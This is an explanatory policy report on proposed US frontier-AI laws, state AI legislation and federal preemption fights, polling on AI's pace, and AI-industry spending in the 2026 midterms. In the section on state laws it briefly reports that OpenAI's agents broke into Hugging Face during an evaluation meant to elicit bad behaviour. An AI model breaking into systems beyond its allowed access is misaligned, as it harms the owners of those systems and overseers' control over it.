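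The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review the threshold at least every two years and consider advances in efficiency, but they could only raise it. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the aim is to reach the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. Allowing increases makes sense because, as chips get cheaper, companies with harmless models will start to cross 10^26. But efficiency also lets dangerous models fall below the threshold. Raising it would make that problem worse, and lowering it would require a new law.

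The sponsors address worries about coverage mainly by looking at money as well as computing. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, tying duties to research spending spares smaller innovators from red tape. The spending test is sensible for that purpose, but it does not solve the efficiency problem, because a developer must cross the compute threshold before its spending matters. It also leaves a gap. A company that spends billions on research but has no product to sell, and less than $50 million in revenue, would not count as "large," so it would not need a safety plan or an audit. It would still have to report incidents and obey emergency orders.

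A company has other ways to get a capable model without crossing the threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training and any later fine-tuning, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting one long training run into several short ones. It doesn't count the computing used to run the model, so a company could improve results by letting a model think for longer or by running many copies. A small model trained on a large one's outputs might also stay below the threshold, although an emergency order against the large model would usually cover it.

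The other bills would let officials adjust the thresholds more freely. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The homeland security secretary would update the Kill Switch Act's definitions every year and could lower the threshold without waiting for Congress.

The secretary might have to lower the $100 million threshold often, because that bill measures computing by its cost. Suppose a rented chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour. The example company's training run would need about 139 million chip-hours and cost about $417 million, well above the threshold. At that price, $100 million buys 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If prices halved, it would buy 2.4 × 10^26, so a developer could train a more powerful model without being covered. More efficient training would also weaken the rule.

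Perhaps the best approach would be to choose which models officials must test by the computing power used to train them, and then let the test results determine what happens next. The Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to the first step, but it leaves a future Congress to decide what should follow from the results.

### Models used only inside the company

A company's most dangerous model may be one it never releases. Developers test new models for months before release, and an AI that helps design its successor can do all of that design work inside the company. A bill that regulates only releases would not cover the recursive self-improvement that worries Khanna and Amodei.

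The Risk Evaluation Act mostly leaves a developer's internal use of its models uncovered. Its ban applies to deploying a model in interstate or foreign commerce, so the developer could probably keep using an untested model for its own research. The Kill Switch Act has the same gap, since it covers models offered to others.

The Sanders–Casar bill would apply to internal models because it would pause development itself and have the new department monitor frontier systems at every stage. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

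The FRONTIER Act also covers models that developers use internally before release. The Commerce Department could suspend internal use, the licensed evaluator would have to examine it, and large developers would normally send the government a summary of its risks every three months. The public would learn less, because the report on each new model is due only at release. Three months is a long time between summaries if AI research is speeding up as much as METR thinks.

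The FRONTIER Act would also make the commerce secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders under other laws. But it could undermine the Kill Switch Act, which would give a similar power to the homeland security secretary. Another law could authorise such an order only if it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section, and the Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a developer could ask a court to block a Homeland Security shutdown order, arguing that only Commerce had the power to issue it.

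## How have the American parties fought over state AI laws?

Congress has never passed a law on frontier AI, so the states wrote the first binding rules. Technology companies then asked Congress to override the state laws, which is called preemption. The bills to test, pause or ban frontier models have stayed in committee, but preemption came to a floor vote in both chambers in 2025.

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Only a handful concern frontier models. Many of the others deal with faked images, chatbots for children, or software that helps employers choose whom to hire.

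### One rulebook or fifty?

The main argument for preemption is that companies can't follow a patchwork of conflicting state laws. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that he found it hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example that Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave at a debate in December 2026. Some online safety laws require a company to check its users' ages but restrict the personal information it could use to do so. A company can't resolve such a conflict by obeying the strictest rule. Schruers also thinks small businesses suffer most, because they may have to leave a state where compliance costs too much.

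CCIA, a group whose members want preemption, estimates that it would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's assumption that companies would adopt AI faster without state laws.

The argument that a patchwork of state laws burdens companies is weaker for frontier developers. California and New York have similar requirements, and a company that meets the stricter rule on each point will mostly comply with both states' laws. Those laws also put the heaviest duties on very large companies, which can afford lawyers to help them comply.

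Defenders of state laws reply that there is no federal law to take their place. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said a ban on state rules would have offered "nothing in return at the federal level". States can also try out ideas for Congress. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told The New Republic that the FRONTIER Act draws on the California and New York laws.

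The effects of an AI catastrophe would reach beyond any one state, but California's legislators answer only to Californians. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Industry has asked Congress to preempt state laws before writing a federal one, while the states want to see the federal law before theirs are preempted.

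### What states ask of frontier developers

California's Democratic legislature passed the first major frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers to plan how to prevent catastrophes, undergo yearly audits, and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

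Some of the strongest opposition came from other Democrats. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it. Before the final vote, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. He made these changes partly to meet Anthropic's objections.

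Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones could be just as dangerous. But a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so this objection can't have been decisive. The important difference is that SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do about risks, and doesn't forbid them to release a dangerous model. An earlier draft of SB 53 required independent audits, but Wiener removed them before the bill passed.

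New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and cut the fines.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act as first passed, New York | RAISE Act as amended, New York |
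|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety plan, yearly audits, ability to shut down | Publish a safety plan and risk reports | Publish a safety plan | Publish a safety plan |
| Can the law forbid a release? | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
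| Heaviest fine | 30% of the cost of the computing used for training | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Signed, December 2025 |

SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $30 million for a repeated violation involving a model that cost $100 million in computing to train. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, about 1% of that cost.

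The Hindustan Times reported that California's SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, because this happened during an evaluation designed to elicit bad behaviour. Newsom has since moved back towards SB 1047, the bill he vetoed, by telling officials in September 2026 to explore a kill switch that resembles the bill's shutdown requirement. Khanna has changed even more, from urging a veto of SB 1047 to calling for a pause.

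Another California bill, SB 813, proposed in 2025 by Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Companies would have had a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but victims might have found it harder to win compensation, and the certifiers would have had an incentive to please the developers who were their customers. The bill did not pass that year.

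### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the budget bill that Trump called "One Big, Beautiful Bill". The ban covered any state law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, but exempted laws with criminal penalties. If it had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53 when that act took effect the following January.

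The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025, with only Republicans voting in favour. Two Republicans, Thomas Massie and Warren Davidson, joined every Democrat who voted in opposing it, as Caldwell (2025) reported in *House Passes ‘Big, Beautiful’ Budget Bill*. But the bill also contained Trump's tax cuts and immigration spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for it, wrote in June that she had not known the AI clause was there. She said she would have voted against the bill if she had known, which would have been enough to defeat it.

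Republicans had good reason to use a budget bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. However, Senate rules keep out provisions that have little to do with the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money. In the version that reached the floor, a state that regulated AI would have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The fund averaged $10 million a state, which California could easily have given up, but some senators feared that their states might also lose existing grants for internet access.

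Seventeen of the 27 Republican governors wrote to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, asking him to remove the clause. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led them. Utah's Spencer Cox also joined them, according to Deseret News' *Senate rescinds AI ban* (2025).

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected because the moratorium threatened her state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On the last weekend in June, Cruz offered her a five-year moratorium that would spare laws on child safety and artists' voices. Trump called this "a terrific agreement", according to Cruz. But the exemptions would not have covered a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so they might have had little effect. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's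 senior Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole moratorium.

After 4 a.m. the next day, 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI regulation from the budget bill. The only senator to vote against removing it was Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the whole bill, as Brown and O'Brien reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025).

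The Senate vote makes the moratorium look less popular among Republicans than it was. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the clause, only four Republicans were needed to remove it. Once the deal with Blackburn had collapsed, Cruz's side had probably lost, and its members had nothing to gain by defending an unpopular clause on the record. Cruz proposed a voice vote, which would not have recorded how each senator voted, but Blackburn insisted on a recorded one, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Cruz then voted to remove his own proposal. The vote shows that the moratorium could not get a majority, but the 52 Republicans who voted to remove it did not necessarily dislike it.

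The vote was not a judgement on frontier AI either. Blackburn spoke about children, entertainers and podcasters, and no frontier safety law was yet in force in California or New York. She also said that Congress could not block state laws until it passed protections of its own. In March 2026 she published a draft "Trump America AI Act", which the law firm Alston & Bird found broadly in line with the White House's priorities. She seems to have objected more to removing state laws without replacing them than to a national standard.

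### The defence bill and Trump's order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. A supermajority of the Congressional Progressive Caucus voted to make opposition its official position. Over 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress against the proposal, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, and several Republican governors opposed it too.

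Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI* reported that Hakeem Jeffries avoided the question on 1 December 2025, saying that it had not reached "the leadership level yet". The next day Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. In remarks carried by PYMNTS, a business news site, he explained that it was "a bill that you have to build a separate coalition on". Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House but did not have that coalition.

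Trump acted alone on 11 December. In his order, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that state laws create a patchwork, push ideological bias into AI models, and sometimes regulate business beyond a state's borders. He told officials to do several things about them:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
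- The commerce secretary had to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose some federal broadband money, though not the part that pays for building networks.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
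- Two White House advisers had to draft a law for Congress. It could not preempt state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure, or the state's own use of AI.

The FCC's task bears most directly on frontier companies, because SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. The exemptions limit what the White House could ask Congress for, but not which laws the task force could challenge.

The administration's constitutional argument follows a memo that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published in September, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. The firm argued that because the Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states, a state may not burden that trade excessively. Courts have accepted versions of this argument, but not that a state law is invalid merely because it affects companies elsewhere. In 2023 the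 Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states.

### Colorado, Minnesota and Utah

The first big target was Colorado's 2024 law, which required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that mainly requires companies to disclose when they use AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

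Polis had doubts about Colorado's original law when he signed it in 2024 and had wanted changes ever since, so the lawsuits may not be why the state repealed it. The administration continued to oppose the law. On 1 July the FTC proposed a statement that laws like Colorado's were invalid where they conflicted with federal rules, although Colorado had already repealed its law, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

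Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the Justice Department supported xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. This must have been awkward for Republicans who had defended preemption by promising to leave protective laws alone. Neither the Minnesota law nor the Colorado law is about frontier safety.

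The White House had more success against a Republican bill in Utah. In early 2026 Fiefia proposed requiring developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California does. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which then died. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that Fiefia then challenged a sitting Republican state senator and won the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. We can't tell how much AI affected the result, but defying the White House didn't stop him from winning. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

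### How well do the parties control their members?

Democrats in Congress have been fairly united against sweeping preemption, but they have not united behind strict state laws. Legislators in California and New York wrote strict bills, which Democratic governors then vetoed or weakened. Governors may be more cautious than legislators because the state budget depends on taxes from AI companies, and governors get the blame if those companies leave. Governor Gavin Newsom of California may also have been thinking of a presidential campaign.

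Industry pressure also played a part, though its effect is hard to separate from the governors' own views. It does not always work. In May 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

Republican officials are divided by the office they hold. Many governors and state legislators defended their states' powers against a president of their own party, while most Republicans in Congress were willing to give up those powers as long as the clause doing so was part of a popular bill. Utah's Republican governor opposed the moratorium, but the Republican-controlled state Senate still let Fiefia's bill die.

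### From the White House framework to December 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the proposal that Trump's order had called for. The four-page document made 27 recommendations, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The main one was for Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" and replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard". How many state laws this would preempt depends on what counts as undue. Trump's officials had called a Utah bill unfixable even though it mostly required disclosure, so they would probably have counted even light requirements as undue.

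The next serious attempt at preemption was bipartisan. In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. One of them, Fiefia, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed the preemption.

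On 24 September a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). A federal law can add to state laws, so this request is compatible with defending them.

In October the attorney general, Todd Blanche, merged the task force against state AI laws into a larger one that mainly pursues criminals and foreign governments that misuse AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported that the new group would take over the old one's staff and open cases, so the lawsuits can continue as part of its work.

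The November elections made sweeping preemption much less likely. From January, Republicans will need Democratic votes to pass it in either chamber. In her November summary of her revised bill, Trahan proposes "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. If Congress does nothing, the states will keep their laws and can write more. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. They have also won the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio. Attorneys general often enforce state laws and defend them in court.

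A federal floor would not give companies the single set of rules they want, since any state could still go further. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, thinks this would matter less if Congress matched the strongest state protections. Courts might still struggle to decide which law is stronger. For example, if the federal law required yearly audits and incident reports within 72 hours, and a state required reports within 24 hours but no audits, a judge would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

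## Do voters divide by party on the pace of AI?

Most Democrats and most Republicans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. Democrats say so more often, and the gap has probably grown since 2025, when several surveys showed almost no difference between the parties.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei called for pacing. Asked about the speed of AI's development, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans.

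People who say AI is developing "too fast" might want a pause, stricter safety tests, or just fewer data centres nearby, and they might not be thinking of frontier models at all. Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, worried most that self-driving trucks would take his job. About 8 in 10 adults in the poll thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

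The overall figure hardly changed during 2026. In February, 63% of the 5,119 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) said that AI was advancing too quickly. Since 2021, Pew has also asked whether AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% in summer 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). So the summer's incidents and Amodei's essay don't seem to have made Americans as a whole much more worried about pace, though the two parties may have moved in opposite directions.

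Most Republicans also want more regulation. In an ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats, 66% of independents and 54% of Republicans (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans backed stricter regulation. Neither result shows whether Republicans would accept a law that slowed development.

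Democratic and Republican voters differ more on some dangers of AI than on others. In the ABC poll, majorities in both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems. But 66% of Democrats saw a high risk of greater economic inequality, compared with 36% of Republicans. The figures for human extinction were 40% and 24%. Democratic politicians who talk about oligarchs are therefore raising the worry that divides voters most. More Republicans would agree with them if they talked about hacking.

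### Has a party gap opened?

From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). The difference had disappeared by June 2025, when Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults and found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

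The parties were just as close on policy in January 2025, when the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled 1,228 people. In each party, 74% supported compulsory safety measures and government approval before companies release advanced models. Asked to choose between banning more powerful AI and having no regulation, 47% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans chose the ban, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*.

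Pollsters asked different questions in 2026, so most of these results can't show how far the parties have moved. The closest match is a question about whether AI is good or bad for society. In June 2025, 46% of Democratic voters and 42% of Republican voters said bad, according to Fox News' *Voter sentiment on AI improves, but skepticism remains*. In the ABC poll of October 2026, the figures were 63% and 47%. About a tenth of Fox's respondents in each party chose neither answer, while nearly everyone in ABC's poll picked one. That difference could explain the 5-point rise among Republicans, but not the 17-point rise among Democrats. The gap seems to have widened mainly because more Democrats now think AI is bad for society.

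In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters conducted between 27 February and 3 March 2026, 56% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans had negative feelings about AI, as Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reported. In April, 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable opinion of AI, while 53% of Republicans had a favourable one, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*.

The party gap on pace itself may have opened later. In a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* between 29 May and 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's figures in September were 76% and 54%. YouGov had more undecided respondents, but this can't explain why AP-NORC's Republican figure was lower. Only about 6% of Republicans in YouGov's poll gave an answer other than "too quickly" or "about the right pace", and pressing undecided people to choose would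 not reduce the number who answer "too quickly".

The party gap on regulation was already wide early in the year and stayed wide. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, one in February and March and the other in June and July. In both, Democrats were over 20 points more likely than Republicans to say that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so comparing them is more reliable than comparing separate polls.

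| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI is bad for society | Fox News, June 2025 | 46% | 42% | 4 |
| AI is bad for society | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
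| Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Government is not doing enough | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 80% | 54% | 26 |

The gaps of 1, 4 and 5 points in the table may be due to chance, but the gaps of 16 points or more are too large for that. If a poll includes 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, each party's figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the gap between the parties has a margin of about 7 points.

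The evidence that the gap on pace grew over the summer is weaker because it rests on one poll from each of two organisations. YouGov's results also vary between polls. In mid-May, 71% of all respondents said "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), but about two weeks later 65% did.

### Do voters follow their leaders?

People who know little about a subject often adopt the view of a leader or party they trust. Political scientists call the leader's statement a party cue. Trump gave Republicans a clear cue in September when he called AI's risks a hoax. Some Republicans may have followed it, which would help explain their lower figure in the AP-NORC poll. Some Democrats may also have moved the other way because Trump had taken a side.

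Researchers could test this by telling a random half of respondents that Trump opposes a slowdown, telling the other half nothing, and then asking everyone the same question. If Republicans who were told Trump's position supported a slowdown less than Republicans who were not, the cue would be the likely reason. Ordinary polls have no such control group, so when opinion shifts between two of them, the cause could be Trump, the Hugging Face breach or something else.

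Voters' answers to some questions clearly depend on who holds the White House. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that in 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Respondents were probably thinking of whoever was president, since few can have changed their minds that much about what officials know.

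The gap between the parties on regulation is harder to interpret because some answers may reflect opinions of Trump more than of AI. When a pollster asks whether the government has done too little, a Republican who wants strict rules may be reluctant to criticise Trump, and a Democrat who dislikes him may say yes without having thought much about AI. The AI Policy Institute's January 2025 question asked about a policy, not a president's performance, which may partly explain why the parties gave the same answer.

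Republicans are also split over Trump's handling of AI. In the ABC poll, 80% of those who identify with his MAGA movement approved of it, but only 49% of other Republicans did.

Opinion on data centres is the best evidence that Republican voters don't simply follow Trump, who strongly supports building them. In the Annenberg surveys, Republican opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 39% in the spring to 54% in the summer, while Democratic opposition rose from 57% to 69%. Republicans may be more willing to disagree with Trump about a building they can see or their own power bills than about AI models' future capabilities.

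### How much does the wording matter?

Slowing AI development is most popular when the question doesn't mention a drawback. In August 2023, a YouGov poll of 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute found that 72% wanted to slow it down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox.

Two later polls mentioned China and got very different results. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI should be developed carefully, to manage the risks, or rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in 10 chose the careful approach. In March 2026 Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was riskier, and 43% chose letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, while 33% chose imposing strict regulations that might let a country like China take the lead.

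Some of the difference arises because 23% of Napolitan's respondents were not sure. Among the rest, 57% chose the cautious answer, still far below Fox's 80%. The wording probably explains most of the remaining difference. Almost nobody objects to being careful, and Fox's careful approach might not involve the government, whereas Napolitan's question mentioned "strict government regulations". Trump's supporters and critics could each quote one of these polls as evidence that the public agrees with them about China.

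In the Napolitan poll, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to call light regulation the bigger risk, by 48% to 42%. This is surprising because Republicans care more about the global AI race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 54% of Republicans thought it extremely or very important for America to lead the world in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats. Some Republican leaders warn that a slowdown would cost America its lead, but only 17% of Republicans thought that America was ahead of China, and 30% thought that China was ahead.

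Pollsters have asked less directly about the benefits that a slowdown might delay. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that most registered voters wanted the government to put protecting the public interest before promoting innovation. But "innovation" is abstract, and a question about a delayed cancer treatment might get a different answer. In the Annenberg surveys, medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which more people expected AI to help than to harm, and 57% in each party expected it to help. Support for a pause would probably fall among both Democrats and Republicans if the question said it would delay new treatments.

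Polls from advocacy groups need extra care, but their results can be close to other pollsters'. In early 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reported that 55% of voters in closely fought Senate races were more concerned than excited about AI and 19% were more excited. Pew's figures for all adults that June were 52% and 9%, with most of the others equally concerned and excited. A sponsor may have more influence through its choice of questions. For example, the institute made people choose between a ban and no regulation, leaving out the moderate rules that most of them had supported elsewhere in the same poll.

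### Does AI decide anyone's vote?

A voter can agree that AI is moving too fast and still base their vote on other issues. Political scientists call the weight people give an issue its salience, and pollsters get very different results depending on how they measure it.

Voters call AI important when pollsters ask about it alone. In a May 2026 Fox News poll reported by Balara, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI. But voters can call any number of issues urgent when they don't have to rank them.

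Exit polls from the November midterms suggest that AI mattered less to voters than some other issues. Over half said data centres were a major factor in their vote, but about nine in 10 said the same about government corruption, and a similar share about the cost of living (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

CNN asked voters for their top concern. The economy came first with 39%, followed by democracy with 32% and immigration with 14%, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). Health care, foreign policy and crime made up the remaining 15%. The six answers add up to 100%, so CNN apparently did not offer AI as a choice, and its poll doesn't measure how many voters would have put AI first.

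Republican voters show most clearly that people can agree on an issue without voting on it. Most of them told CBS that they opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. NDTV Profit (2026) reported that across all parties, two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll expected AI to harm society more than it helps. Legislators may be able to ignore this opinion if few people vote on it, but that would become riskier if another incident made AI more salient, because most voters would already believe there was a problem.

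Neither party has much of an advantage on AI yet. In NBC's poll in March, 20% of voters thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% chose Democrats, while 33% said neither party was doing a good job. In September, 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it.

Democrats and Republicans were roughly level in the ABC poll in April. By October, Democrats led 26% to 19%, but 49% still trusted neither party. A Fox News poll in April had Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%. Almost everyone in that poll named a party, so its figures probably include many people who would have said "neither" if offered the choice.

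## What part did AI play in the 2026 midterm elections?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. During the campaign, two rival political networks, both funded largely by people and companies in the AI industry, spent more than $110 million trying to elect candidates who shared their views on regulation. Voters also restricted data centres in more than 40 places. It is hard to tell whether AI changed who won, because the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm and voters were also unhappy about prices.

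### The two networks

Leading the Future, a political network that started in August 2025, wants one light set of federal rules to replace state AI laws. Its biggest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and the Brockmans gave $25 million together, according to HR NEWS (2026), which summarised The Intercept's analysis of federal records. The network includes the super PACs Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

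Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. They want frontier companies to disclose more about their models, tighter controls on chip exports, and no federal ban on state AI laws. Their network includes a nonprofit, Public First Action, and a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. The New Republic reported that Anthropic had given the nonprofit $40 million by September 2026. The Intercept found that Anthropic gave the money on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. This condition may matter less than it seems, because using Anthropic's money for lobbying leaves the nonprofit with more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

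Published totals for the networks differ widely, partly because some include pledges. Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission. The larger figure covers the whole network and may include pledges. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network said in April it had raised more than $140 million, while NDTV Profit describes the same sum as committed. Pledges can fall through, as when Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million.

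Spending figures also depend on the date and what they include. WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* gives totals for congressional races in June, while UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives Leading the Future's total for the primaries. The Intercept counted $50.7 million in primary spending by both networks. Subtracting Leading the Future's total leaves about $23 million for Public First.

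| What the figure counts | Leading the Future | Public First | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional races, to mid-June | $23.5 million | $16.6 million | WKAR |
| Primaries | $27.4 million | about $23 million | UA.News, HR NEWS |
| General election, to 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million | HR NEWS |
| Whole campaign | at least $54 million | over $63 million, by its own count | NDTV Profit |

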